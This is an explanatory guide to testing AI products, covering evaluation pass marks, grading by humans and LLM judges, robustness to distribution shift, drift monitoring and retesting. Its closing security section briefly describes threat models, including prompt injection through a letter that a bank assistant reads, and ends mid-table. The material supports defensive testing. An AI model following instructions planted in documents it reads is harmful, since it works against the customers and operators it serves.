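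Each risk needs its own kind of test. To test for bias, for instance, a tester can submit the same loan application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the recommendations. To test for invented answers, the tester should also ask questions that the assistant ought to decline. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), removes one piece of information at a time from the material an AI application may use, then checks whether the application still tries to answer the question about the missing information.

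IMDA recommends setting the pass mark before the test. For known prompts that seek illegal content, the mark should be zero failures. For less serious faults, the tester can compare the application with its previous version or with the people who used to do the work. Litmus, a GovTech testing service with 1,600 prompts, requires 95% safe responses by default. IMDA allows an organisation to lower its pass mark after the test if it documents a good reason, such as a new safeguard that catches the errors later. An independent laboratory should accept the lower mark only after testing the application with that safeguard in place.

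IMDA suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. This is enough to find common faults but not to rule out rare ones. If 50 randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. With 200 prompts, it could be 1.5%.

The guide greatly underestimates how many prompts testers need to detect very rare failures. It repeats the pilot report's claim that about 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 prompts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts. With the few hundred used in most of the pilot's trials, a tester would almost certainly miss the failure.

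### Testing Singapore Airlines' search assistant

In another IMDA project, the testing firm Resaro tested an assistant that answers travel questions on Singapore Airlines' public website. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the trial step by step.

The assistant uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The assistant searches only the airline's databases, by keyword and by meaning.

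The testers began with five risks: inaccurate answers, toxic answers, biased answers, privacy violations and manipulation by users. They judged how severe and how likely each one was, given the airline's existing safeguards. One safeguard places every question between two sets of instructions, the second of which repeats the main safety rules. The testers concluded that inaccurate or incomplete answers were the main remaining concern, because a traveller with wrong information about entry requirements could lose money. The airline's own risk assessment had also identified this as a key concern.

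Concentrating on one risk allowed a thorough test, but it meant assuming that the safeguards against the other four worked. Resaro does not report testing those safeguards, so the trial provides no evidence that the assistant keeps data private or resists manipulation.

The airline supplied questions from its internal tests, with the correct answers and the documents that the assistant should find. Resaro expanded these into a set of 2,800. About two thirds were new questions and answers written by a language model, and the rest were versions of the airline's questions with changes such as misspellings and synonyms. The airline had already improved the assistant after its internal tests, so the assistant may have done better on these altered questions than it would on entirely new ones. The set was also not a random sample of what customers ask, so a score of 95% would not mean that 95% of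 customers get a correct answer.

To grade an answer, Resaro had a language model split both the answer and the reference answer into separate factual claims. A language model acting as a judge then compared the two lists. *Precision* is the share of the assistant's claims that the reference answer supports, and *recall* is the share of the reference claims that the assistant included.

Suppose the reference answer is that a traveller needs a visa and a passport valid for six months. The assistant's answer lists a visa, a passport valid for three months and a vaccination certificate. The reference supports only one of these three claims, the visa, so precision is 1/3. The answer includes one of the two reference claims, so recall is 1/2. The *F1 score* combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.4 here.

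The vaccination certificate counts as an error even if the country requires one, because it isn't in the reference answer. The scores therefore depend on the quality of the reference answers, and Resaro does not report whether people checked the ones written by a language model. Resaro acknowledges as a limitation that all claims count equally, so a wrong passport rule lowers the score no more than a wrong remark about the airport lounge.

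Resaro then used three more measures to find the source of the errors. Two show whether the search found all the necessary documents and whether it returned irrelevant ones. The third, *faithfulness*, is the share of claims in the answer that the retrieved documents support. If the search found the right page and the model still wrote "three months", faithfulness is low and the airline should work on the model or its instructions. If the search returned the page for a different country, faithfulness may still be high, but the airline needs to fix the search.

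Resaro published none of the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how often the assistant was wrong or how much misspellings affected it. The company lists repeated test runs as a future improvement.

### Tests inside the application

The search and faithfulness measures are examples of what IMDA calls *component testing*. A tester can test one part alone, or remove it and see how the application behaves without it. IMDA recommends component tests even when the final answers look good, because a correct answer can hide a fault. For example, an assistant may retrieve the wrong document but still answer correctly from what its model learned in training. It could then answer incorrectly as soon as the bank changes its fees.

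The application at Changi General Hospital summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up examinations for each patient. The obvious test is to compare its final output with an expert's. Softserve added two tests at intermediate points. In one, it compared the facts the model had extracted from the reports with the correct facts. In the other, it applied the medical guideline's decision tree to the extracted facts and compared the resulting recommendations with the application's.

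If the application overlooks one of three polyps in a report, the summary will look fine except for one number, and a standard summary score might hardly change. The first of Softserve's added tests would catch the error directly. Both tests run as ordinary programs, so they don't rely on another language model to judge the output.

Such tests require more access than a user has. In four of the pilot's trials, the testers struggled because the application did not record its intermediate steps in enough detail.

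When testing an agent, its intermediate steps matter as well as its final result. An agent that booked the right flight but opened private files without permission would pass a test that checked only the booking. IMDA published a second starter kit, this one for agents, in October 2026, on the same day it named Resaro among its first five accredited testers. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses, its decisions, and whether it stays within its permissions.

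### Human graders

People graded answers in 13 of the pilot's 17 trials, either as the main method or to check automatic grades. The graders usually need to know the subject, because a layperson won't notice a wrong dose in a fluent medical summary. The AI Verify Foundation found that organisations underestimate how much of their experts' time a trial takes. Experts help choose the risks and metrics, write or correct the reference answers, check the automatic graders and interpret the results.

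In a contribution to the pilot's report, Shahul E.S. of the evaluation software company Ragas recommends that graders assess only one to three qualities per answer, use pass or fail where there is a clear boundary, and always write down a reason. IMDA also prefers simple scales because people find it hard to apply complicated ones consistently.

Two graders should mark at least some of the answers independently, but a high rate of agreement can be misleading. If each passes 90% of the answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

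kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two graders agree on 90% of the answers but would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The laboratory should then find out what the graders disagree about and clarify the marking rules, because there is little point in training a machine to follow rules that two experts read differently.

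### LLM judges

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades another system's output. Testers used one in 14 of the pilot's trials, mainly because paying people to read thousands of answers would cost too much. In ten trials, testers used fixed rules for simpler tasks, such as checking whether a summary contains the right date. Fixed rules are cheaper and always give the same result for the same answer.

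The tester gives the judge the question, the answer, the marking rule and, if possible, a reference answer or source documents. For the bank's assistant, the rule might be: "Pass the answer only if every fee it mentions is in the attached price list and it omits no fee that the customer would have to pay." A rule like "Is this answer helpful?" leaves the judge to decide what to look for. IMDA also recommends including examples of correct verdicts. Asking the judge to explain its verdicts makes it easier for a person to see why one was wrong.

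Small differences in the scoring rule can change what a test measures. For example, a faithfulness test may require that the documents support each claim, or only that they do not contradict it. An assistant that invents a student discount the documents never mention fails the first version but passes the second.

Judges also have biases. According to IMDA, they can favour longer answers and give different verdicts on different runs. A judge that compares two answers may favour the one shown first, so the laboratory should present each pair in both orders. It can test for length bias by adding a few harmless sentences to some answers and checking whether the verdicts change. Leigh Bates of the accounting and consulting firm PwC warns in the pilot's report that a judge may favour answers from its own family of models, although PwC had not observed this in its own assessments.

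### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even a judge without any of these biases makes mistakes, and they do not cancel out. To measure them, people grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. Let *s* be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *t* the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true rate of right answers is θ, the judge will accept a share of

θ × *s* + (1 − θ) × (1 − *t*).

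The first part comes from right answers and the second from wrong ones that the judge lets through. Solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 90% of an assistant's answers, and that it accepts 98% of right answers (*s* = 0.98) and rejects 50% of wrong ones (*t* = 0.50). The true rate is (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.40/0.48, or about 83%. Of 1,000 answers, about 833 are right, and the judge accepts 817 of them. It also accepts 83 of the 167 wrong ones, for a total of 900.

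This judge agrees with the human graders on 90% of the answers but misses half of the errors, so laboratories should report *s* and *t* separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a judge's errors can bias the measured accuracy in either direction. This judge overstates the accuracy of any assistant that is right less than 96% of the time and understates it for better ones.

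The corrected figure is also less certain than it looks, because the laboratory only has estimates of *s* and *t*. If the observed rate *p* comes from *n* answers, and people graded *m*₁ right answers and *m*₀ wrong ones, the variance is approximately

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₀ + θ² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* + *t* − 1)².

Suppose the judge graded 1,000 answers, and people graded another 200, of which 167 were right and 33 wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of right answers then runs from about 75% to 91%. A laboratory that treated the judge as perfect would report an interval of 88% to 92%, which excludes 83%, the midpoint of the first interval.

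The 200 human grades alone give an interval of about 78% to 89%, so in this example the laboratory would have got a more precise result by ignoring the judge. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, for an application with a true rate of 90%, a judge must grade about 93% of right answers and about 93% of wrong answers correctly before its corrected results can be more precise than human grades alone. This holds even if the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers.

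Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. None was accurate enough to beat human grading alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Stronger models have come out since, so a laboratory needs to measure how accurate its own judge is on its own task.

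Another method, PPI++, starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the human-graded answers).

If people pass 83.5% of the 200 answers, and the judge passes 92% of those but only 90% of the other 1,000, the 200 were probably a little easier than average. With λ = 0.5, the estimate falls to 82.5%. The laboratory uses the data to calculate the λ that makes the estimate most precise, which is near zero for a poor judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found in simulations that this method remained reliable with much worse judges than the first correction did. Lee and colleagues object that the method can give biased results if the human-graded answers contain a different share of right answers from the rest. A laboratory can avoid this by picking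 the answers for human grading at random from the same trial.

Fiedler also measured how well two judges graded two models' answers to exam questions in mathematics and biology. The measure, *s* + *t* − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. The first correction divides by this number, so at 0.09 an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of about 11 points in the corrected rate.

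The same judge could be much worse at grading one model than the other. In biology, Mistral Large scored 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. When Fiedler measured a judge's errors on only one model and used them to correct the results for both, the corrected results of one comparison confidently favored the worse model. A laboratory that compares two chatbots, or two versions of the same chatbot, therefore needs people to grade a sample of answers from each.

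## Changing conditions: robustness tests and monitoring in use

A test on sampled data only covers the conditions the sample came from. If a factory later changes its lamps or starts painting parts silver, the buyer can no longer use the old result to judge how well the scratch detector works there. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a product was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Before release, laboratories can deliberately change the conditions to measure the product's *robustness*, meaning whether it still behaves acceptably. After release, someone has to watch for unplanned changes.

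### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a camera at a factory gate recognises vehicles correctly in 95% of its pictures by day and 60% by night. The laboratory's test set contains nine day pictures for every night picture, so the measured accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. A buyer whose gate is equally busy day and night gets 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5% with the same camera. A buyer who knows the separate day and night accuracies and needs 85% overall can work out that at least about 71% of the pictures must be taken by day.

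In this example only the mix of inputs changes. Two other things can change as well. With *x* for an input and *y* for its correct answer, the three kinds of shift are:

| Kind of shift | What changes | Scratch detector |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input *x* occurs | The factory installs a dimmer lamp |
| Prior shift (or label shift) | How often each answer *y* occurs | A better paint makes scratches rarer |
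| Concept drift | Which answer is correct for a given *x* | The customer starts rejecting marks that used to be acceptable |

Prior shift can make a product look broken when it works as well as before. Suppose a detector finds 95% of scratched parts and wrongly rejects 2% of intact ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 parts are scratched, the detector rejects 950 scratched parts and 1,980 intact ones, so about one rejected part in three is scratched. If better paint reduces the number of scratched parts to 100, the detector rejects 95 scratched parts and 1,998 intact ones, so only about one rejected part in 22 is scratched. The inspectors who recheck the rejects may well conclude that the detector has got worse.

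It isn't always clear whether a shift has happened. Schweighofer and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether the application domain has changed or its original description covered only part of it. In the second case, the product was never properly tested for its intended use.

### Added noise, blur and weather

The cheapest way to test changed conditions is to edit the test photographs. A program adds random speckle, blur or fog, or lowers the contrast, and the laboratory runs the product on the edited versions. These don't need new labels because they show the same parts as the originals.

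*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) gives the usual definition of *corruption robustness*. For a product *f* and a set of corruptions *c*, it is the average over all *c* of

P( *f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y* ),

which is the product's accuracy on edited inputs, averaged over the kinds of editing. This gives every corruption the same weight, although, as the paper notes, nobody can be certain how often each occurs in the real world. Suppose detector A scores 80% under noise, blur and fog alike, while detector B scores 95% under noise and blur but 50% under fog. Both average 80%, but a factory that never has fog should buy B.

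Averaging results over severity levels causes a similar problem. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers on photographs with seven levels of contrast change and found that the models' ranking could differ between levels.

Testing one corruption and assuming the others will give similar results is also risky. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, checked whether different corruptions rank models similarly. Of 253 pairs of corruptions, only one had a correlation between model rankings above 0.90, and seven more were between 0.80 and 0.90.

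Real weather often combines several difficulties. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) edits street photographs to add fog, rain, snowfall, snow on the ground and low light. Each scene yields one clear picture and 102 edited ones, 92 of which combine two or three factors. Testing every combination of the five factors at the experiment's nine levels would take 59,049 (9⁵) versions of each scene, so a laboratory has to choose the combinations that matter most in the application domain.

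### Artificial and real conditions

TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found developers using image filters in place of real operating conditions, which leaves those conditions out of both the training data and the test. A filter that darkens a photograph, for example, doesn't reproduce the motion blur that a longer exposure may cause at night, or the glare that may come from headlights.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, measured how much this matters for models that label each pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They trained all the models on the same collection of street photographs. They then tested them on photographs with 15 artificial corruptions, at the middle of five severities, and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlations between the models' scores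 were:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Measured by squared correlation, the average score across all corruptions accounts for 58% of the variation between models in real conditions, but artificial fog accounts for only 12% of the variation in real fog. Artificial frost predicted the results in real fog better than artificial fog did. Artificial snow worked well even though it looks different from real snow, so how realistic a filter looks is not a reliable guide to its usefulness.

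Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. This is reasonable for researchers who want to compare many models, but a laboratory usually tests one product against a minimum performance requirement. A correlation can't show whether the product meets it. If every model scored 20 points lower in real fog than in artificial fog, the correlation would be perfect, but a laboratory that used artificial fog would overstate its product's performance in real fog by 20 points.

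Even comparisons between models do not always carry over. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compared three ways to train image models and found that their ranking on natural shifts did not hold on artificial corruptions. The study had only one model each for two of the methods, so this could be chance. *CrowdCC* adjusted its artificial rain and snow until selected measures of the pictures' appearance fell within the range of real weather photographs, but notes that this doesn't show whether the robustness rankings carry over to real weather.

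Artificial corruptions are therefore better for finding weaknesses than for certifying that a product has none. If the detector fails on slightly blurred photographs, the maker has something to investigate. But if it passes with artificial fog, the laboratory still needs to test it on photographs taken in real fog before reporting that the product works in fog.

### New data and new sites

A high test score may not carry over to new data. In the classic demonstration, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image models. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but the models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. The models that did better on the original test still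 did better on the new one.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that most of this drop came from a statistical bias in how the new photographs were selected. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. This is almost as worrying for laboratories as the original finding, because two careful teams can follow the same written procedure and still produce test sets of different difficulty. A laboratory whose result is a few points below the maker's therefore can't assume that the maker cheated.

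A laboratory can test for larger differences by collecting data at sites that played no part in development. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that researchers trained to recognise tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. They compared its results on other X-rays from the same hospital with its results on an American collection. The Shenzhen X-rays were labelled for confirmed tuberculosis, but the American ones were labelled for features associated with it. Part of any difference in the results could come from the labels rather than the patients or machines. To isolate the effect of a new site, a laboratory has to use the same definition of a correct answer at both sites.

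The number of sites matters more than the number of photographs, just as the number of people matters more than the number of samples in biometric tests. Ten thousand photographs from one new factory show very little about how much performance varies between factories.

### Simulation and test chambers

A laboratory can use simulation to produce conditions that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. It can also repeat them exactly, so it knows that a different result comes from the product and not from a change in the weather. LNE lists this repeatability as one advantage of its simulation platform.

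A simulation may leave out effects that matter. *FogDrive* (2026) is a set of simulated driving scenes with three densities of fog. It models the effect of fog on cameras and on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but deliberately leaves radar unaffected. Its makers advise users to check any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

Physical equipment needs checking too. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers of self-driving cars should compare simulated rain with real rain, rather than rely on the intensity set on the device, and then find out whether the difference changes the conclusion of the test. A difference in drop size, for example, may not matter to one sensor but could seriously affect another.

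Physical tests are particularly useful for finding operating limits. A laboratory could dim the scratch detector's lamp in steps and find that the detector recognises 96% of scratches at full brightness, 95% at 80%, 92% at 60% and 71% at 40%. If the requirement is 90%, the maker can state in the instructions that the lamp must have at least 60% of its original brightness. A specific limit like this is more useful to a factory than a certificate calling the detector "robust to lighting changes".

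IABG, a German testing company, says its AI assessments move from simulation to controlled test environments and then to realistic operation. This order makes sense because simulation is cheap enough to use for finding weak points, and testers can then focus the later, more expensive tests on them.

### Metamorphic tests

A *metamorphic test* changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, often none. A scratched part is still scratched in a mirror image, so the detector should give the same answer for both photographs. The laboratory doesn't need to know the correct answer, so the method is useful where labels are expensive or a test oracle is hard to build.

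Suppose a laboratory mirrors 500 photographs and the detector changes its answer on 40 of them. Only two answers are possible, so exactly one answer in each of those 40 pairs must be wrong. The laboratory has found 40 mistakes in 1,000 answers without labelling anything, and the detector's error rate on these photographs is at least 4%. The rate could be much higher, because the detector may have given the same wrong answer to both photographs in many other pairs. For example, a detector that passed every part, defective or not, would show no inconsistencies.

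To test a bank's chatbot, the laboratory could reword a question about a fee or add a spelling mistake, then check whether the chatbot still gives the same fee. It should first repeat the original question several times. If the fee changes in 3% of those runs, only a higher rate after rewording shows that the wording matters.

In other metamorphic tests, the answer should change only in a certain direction. If an editor lengthens a scratch in a photograph, for instance, the detector's score should not fall. The method depends on choosing the right changes, because some that seem harmless can alter the correct answer. Darkening a photograph can make a faint scratch invisible, and even a perfect detector would then have to change its answer.

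### Inputs the product should not judge

No product can handle every input, so products should detect inputs that fall outside their application domain. If a worker's glove covers the camera, the scratch detector should alert someone instead of reporting an intact part. Schweighofer and colleagues define an *out-of-distribution input* as one whose probability under the application domain is at or below a small threshold (*p*(*x*) ≤ ε). Nobody knows *p*(*x*) exactly for photographs, so products estimate how unusual an input is, for instance by measuring its distance from familiar examples or checking how well a model trained on normal photographs can reconstruct it.

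TÜV AUSTRIA requires the maker to describe unusual situations explicitly, much as the maker describes the application domain. For the scratch detector, these situations might include gloves, an empty conveyor belt and parts in a new colour. The tester collects examples of each, sets the alarm threshold on one set of data and measures the detection rate on another.

*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) warns that it is often unrealistic to expect a single threshold to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones perfectly. Suppose 100,000 normal parts and 100 unusual objects pass the camera each month. A sensitive threshold might catch 90 of the unusual objects but also stop 1,000 normal parts. A less sensitive one might stop only 100 normal parts but catch 60 of the unusual objects. The maker has to choose between the thresholds in the risk analysis, and the laboratory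 should report both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

Even a high detection rate applies only to the kinds of objects the laboratory tested. A detector that recognises gloves and empty belts may still classify a photograph of a spanner with high confidence. The laboratory can make the test harder by adding situations that the maker doesn't know about in advance.

Some inputs belong to the application domain but are still difficult, such as a photograph of a part with a very faint mark. A product can estimate its own uncertainty and refer such cases to a person. The laboratory tests whether the product refers the cases it is more likely to get wrong. A product that makes 60 mistakes in 1,000 photographs has an error rate of 6%. If it refers the 100 photographs it is least certain about, and these include 40 of the mistakes, 20 mistakes remain in the other 900 photographs, an error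 rate of 2.2%. If it referred 100 photographs at random, the error rate would stay at about 6%.

The laboratory also has to test what happens after an alarm. The alarm is useless if the conveyor belt keeps moving or if no inspector is on duty to check the part.

### Detecting drift after release

Ideally, the operator of a product would keep measuring its accuracy. But this requires correct answers to compare with the product's outputs, and companies often buy AI products because correct answers are slow or expensive to get. Many operators therefore monitor the inputs for signs of change.

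Schweighofer and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this can work. If the correct answer for each input stays the same, the error rate cannot change by more than the *total variation distance* between the old and new inputs, which is the largest change in the probability of any group of inputs. At the factory gate, the share of night pictures rises from 10% to 50%. If the day and night pictures themselves stay the same, the distance is 0.4, so accuracy can change by at most 40 percentage points. It falls by 14. The limit guarantees that a small shift changes accuracy only slightly, but even a large shift may do no harm.

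The distance is hard to estimate for photographs, so in practice monitors use statistical tests. For the scratch detector, this could work as follows:

1. A neural network compresses each photograph into a short list of numbers, say 32, that describe its main features.
2. The monitor takes 500 photographs from the original test and 500 recent ones.
3. For each of the 32 numbers, it runs a *two-sample test*, which checks whether the old and new values could plausibly come from the same distribution.
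4. If any test gives a clear enough result, the monitor raises an alarm.

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* is a common choice. For every possible value, it compares the share of old photographs below that value with the share of new ones, and takes the largest gap. If 30% of the old photographs but 50% of the new ones have a first number below 0.4, the largest gap is at least 20 percentage points. This test can find changes that a comparison of averages would miss, for example when half the photographs become darker and the other half brighter.

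The monitor applies the Bonferroni correction and runs each of the 32 tests at a significance level of about 0.16%. With 500 photographs on each side, a gap has to reach about 12 percentage points to trigger an alarm. With 10,000 on each side, 2.7 points is enough, so a monitor with a lot of data will raise the alarm over small changes that may not affect performance. Even with the correction, a monitor that runs every week at an overall level of 5% will raise two or three false alarms a year on average.

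An alarm should therefore lead to a check of the product's performance. People label a random sample of recent photographs, and the operator checks whether the product's performance on them meets the minimum requirement. If the factory now makes more red parts than blue ones, and the detector meets its requirement for both colours, the shift is real but harmless. If performance has fallen below the requirement, the operator has to restrict the product's use or have it repaired.

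Some methods try to estimate accuracy without labels. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) compared many of them on image models. Methods based on a model's confidence in its answers may work well on clean data but degrade under distribution shift, when operators need them most. Methods that also used the spread of answers across the classes agreed best with the true ranking of accuracy. They could help an operator decide what to check first, but a good ranking doesn't show that accuracy is still above 90%.

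Monitoring the inputs cannot reveal pure concept drift. If a bank raises its fees, customers may ask the same questions as before, but the chatbot's old answers are now wrong. The operator can only find such changes by regularly checking some answers, even without an alarm.

A laboratory can test the monitor before release. It feeds in a stream of normal photographs, switches to photographs taken with a dimmer lamp, and records how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm. It should also run the monitor on normal data for long enough to count the false alarms, because staff who receive too many will start to ignore alarms.

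### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of outsiders contradicting a maker's figures for a product in use comes from American hospitals. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, sold hundreds of hospitals a model that warned doctors when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

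Wong and colleagues measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83 to its customers, but they found 0.63. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

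In 2022 Epic revised the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. This may help with differences between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital its own version, so a test at one hospital is weaker evidence of how the product performs at another.

A newer evaluation at the same university found a reason the model could look better than it was. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, obtained an AUC of 0.87 when they counted scores from a patient's whole stay, but only 0.62 when they stopped counting once the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only scores from before doctors had acted on a suspicion of sepsis, the AUC was close to what guessing would give. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors were already worried, which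 are of little use as an early warning.

Both evaluations used data from a single university's hospitals, and the researchers were not a testing laboratory. But they had thousands of real cases with known outcomes, which few laboratories have. A laboratory could get similar data by running a product alongside normal work for a few months and hiding its warnings from the staff, so that the warnings can't influence the outcomes used to judge them.

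### Updates and retests

Certificates name a version and a date because statistical test results hold only for the exact model the laboratory tested. Retraining a model on new data can make it better at a new task but worse at an old one, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. A detector retrained to handle silver parts may start to miss scratches on red ones, so the laboratory has to test both colours again.

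Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reassessing a product at planned intervals and after important changes, including retraining, changes in deployment and robustness failures. One practitioner in their survey warned against a new assessment after every minor change. For the scratch detector, a sensible division might be:

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| New wording in the user interface | Confirm that the model and its settings are identical |
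| Replacement lamp of the same type | Short check with a stored set of reference parts |
| New paint colour | Full test on the new colour |
| Different camera | Full test |
| Retrained model | Full test, including all previously approved colours |

Changes that the maker calls minor are the difficult cases. A laboratory can check such a claim by running the old and new versions on the same randomly chosen photographs, which needn't have labels. If both versions give identical answers on 10,000 photographs, the laboratory can be 95% confident that they differ on no more than about 0.03% of inputs in the application domain, and so that accuracy has changed by no more than that. If the two versions differ on 300 photographs, the change wasn't minor, even if the average accuracy is the same.

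Many products now depend on a language model from another company, which can update or withdraw it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) documented an early example by comparing GPT-4's answers to programming problems in March and June 2023. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. The code itself was not necessarily worse, but a product that passed the answers straight to another program would have stopped working.

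After their survey, Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement covering such dependencies. Under it, auditors must identify external models, data and services, assess how a change in them could affect the product, and state how limited access restricts the conclusion. An *AI bill of materials*, an inventory of a product's models, data sets and software, can help with the first step. The survey participants did not rate the new requirement, and nobody has yet tested how well it works.

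A maker can reduce the risk by using a fixed version of the supplier's model while the supplier offers one, and by running a small set of test questions daily to detect unannounced changes. The laboratory should include the supplier's version identifier in the certificate. If the supplier provides no identifier and can change the model at any time, the laboratory can only report how the product performed on the days of the test.

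### Should standards fix the thresholds?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not define "appropriate" robustness, and experts disagree about whether the technical standards should set general requirements for all AI systems or let the details depend on context.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that robustness should be judged in context. They compare the tuberculosis model with an image classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue samples. Both use the same general type of neural network, and researchers measured the performance of both by AUC. But researchers tested the tuberculosis model on patients from another country and the cancer model on deliberately manipulated images. Neither test could replace the other, and a common threshold for "robustness" would have meant different things for the two products.

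General requirements are also quicker to write and easier to maintain. A fixed threshold makes certificates comparable and prevents makers from choosing a limit that their product already meets. This matters in Europe because a product that follows the harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law. If makers could choose their own test and threshold under such a standard, a weak product could gain the same presumption as a good one. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has called in a report for a small number of general requirements that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible.

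They instead propose several layers: general standards that define terms and principles, standards for each field that list the relevant disturbances, and a regularly updated collection of recommended tests and thresholds. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly advise standards bodies to specify what evidence a robustness claim needs, without mandating a single test, metric or threshold.

Their survey doesn't settle the dispute. Of the 128 participants, 83% agreed that audits should use standardised metrics, and 86% agreed that audits should adapt the assessment to the field of use. Another 11% disagreed with using standardised metrics, the highest share for any requirement. Nobody asked the participants about fixed thresholds. Only 143 of the 1,720 people invited replied. Most of the final participants were not experienced auditors, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year of experience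 in assessing robustness.

Fixed thresholds seem to work best for a narrow type of product with one clear task. The FIDO Alliance can set a maximum false accept rate for comparing selfies with identity documents because all the products do the same job and a false accept has similar consequences. A single threshold for all image recognition would be too strict for a detector that inspects garden chairs or too lax for one that looks for tumours. Where no standard sets a threshold, the maker should at least have to publish its own before the laboratory begins testing.

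## Security tests: attacking the product

In a security test, the laboratory searches for inputs that make the product fail, because an attacker will do the same. This differs from a reliability test, where the laboratory samples inputs as they will occur in use, so that the failure rate it measures is roughly the one customers will see. Suppose a bank's assistant reveals confidential information in answer to one in 100,000 ordinary questions. Most customers will never see this happen, and a test with a few hundred random questions will almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who discovers a question that works can ask it every day, so a low failure rate on ordinary questions is poor evidence that the assistant is secure.

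### From threat model to retest

A security test starts with a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. One attacker might be a bank customer who logs in and tries to see other people's balances. Another might have no account but send the bank a letter that the assistant will read. The laboratory has to test for both, because an assistant that keeps customers out of each other's accounts may still follow instructions in a stranger's letter.

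The laboratory and the maker then agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, when they must stop, and what access they get. The testers usually work on a copy of the product with invented customer data. White-box access helps them find weaknesses faster, but a real attacker may not have it, so the report should state which findings depended on it.

Testers often begin with public catalogues of known attacks. The security community OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, and the American research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a collection of techniques for attacking AI. Testers try these techniques, see which ones come close to working, and vary them by hand or with a program.

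They rate each finding by how much harm it could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it. For the bank's assistant, the result might look like this:

| Finding | Attempts that work | Consequence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| It writes a rude poem about the bank | 60% | Embarrassment | Low |
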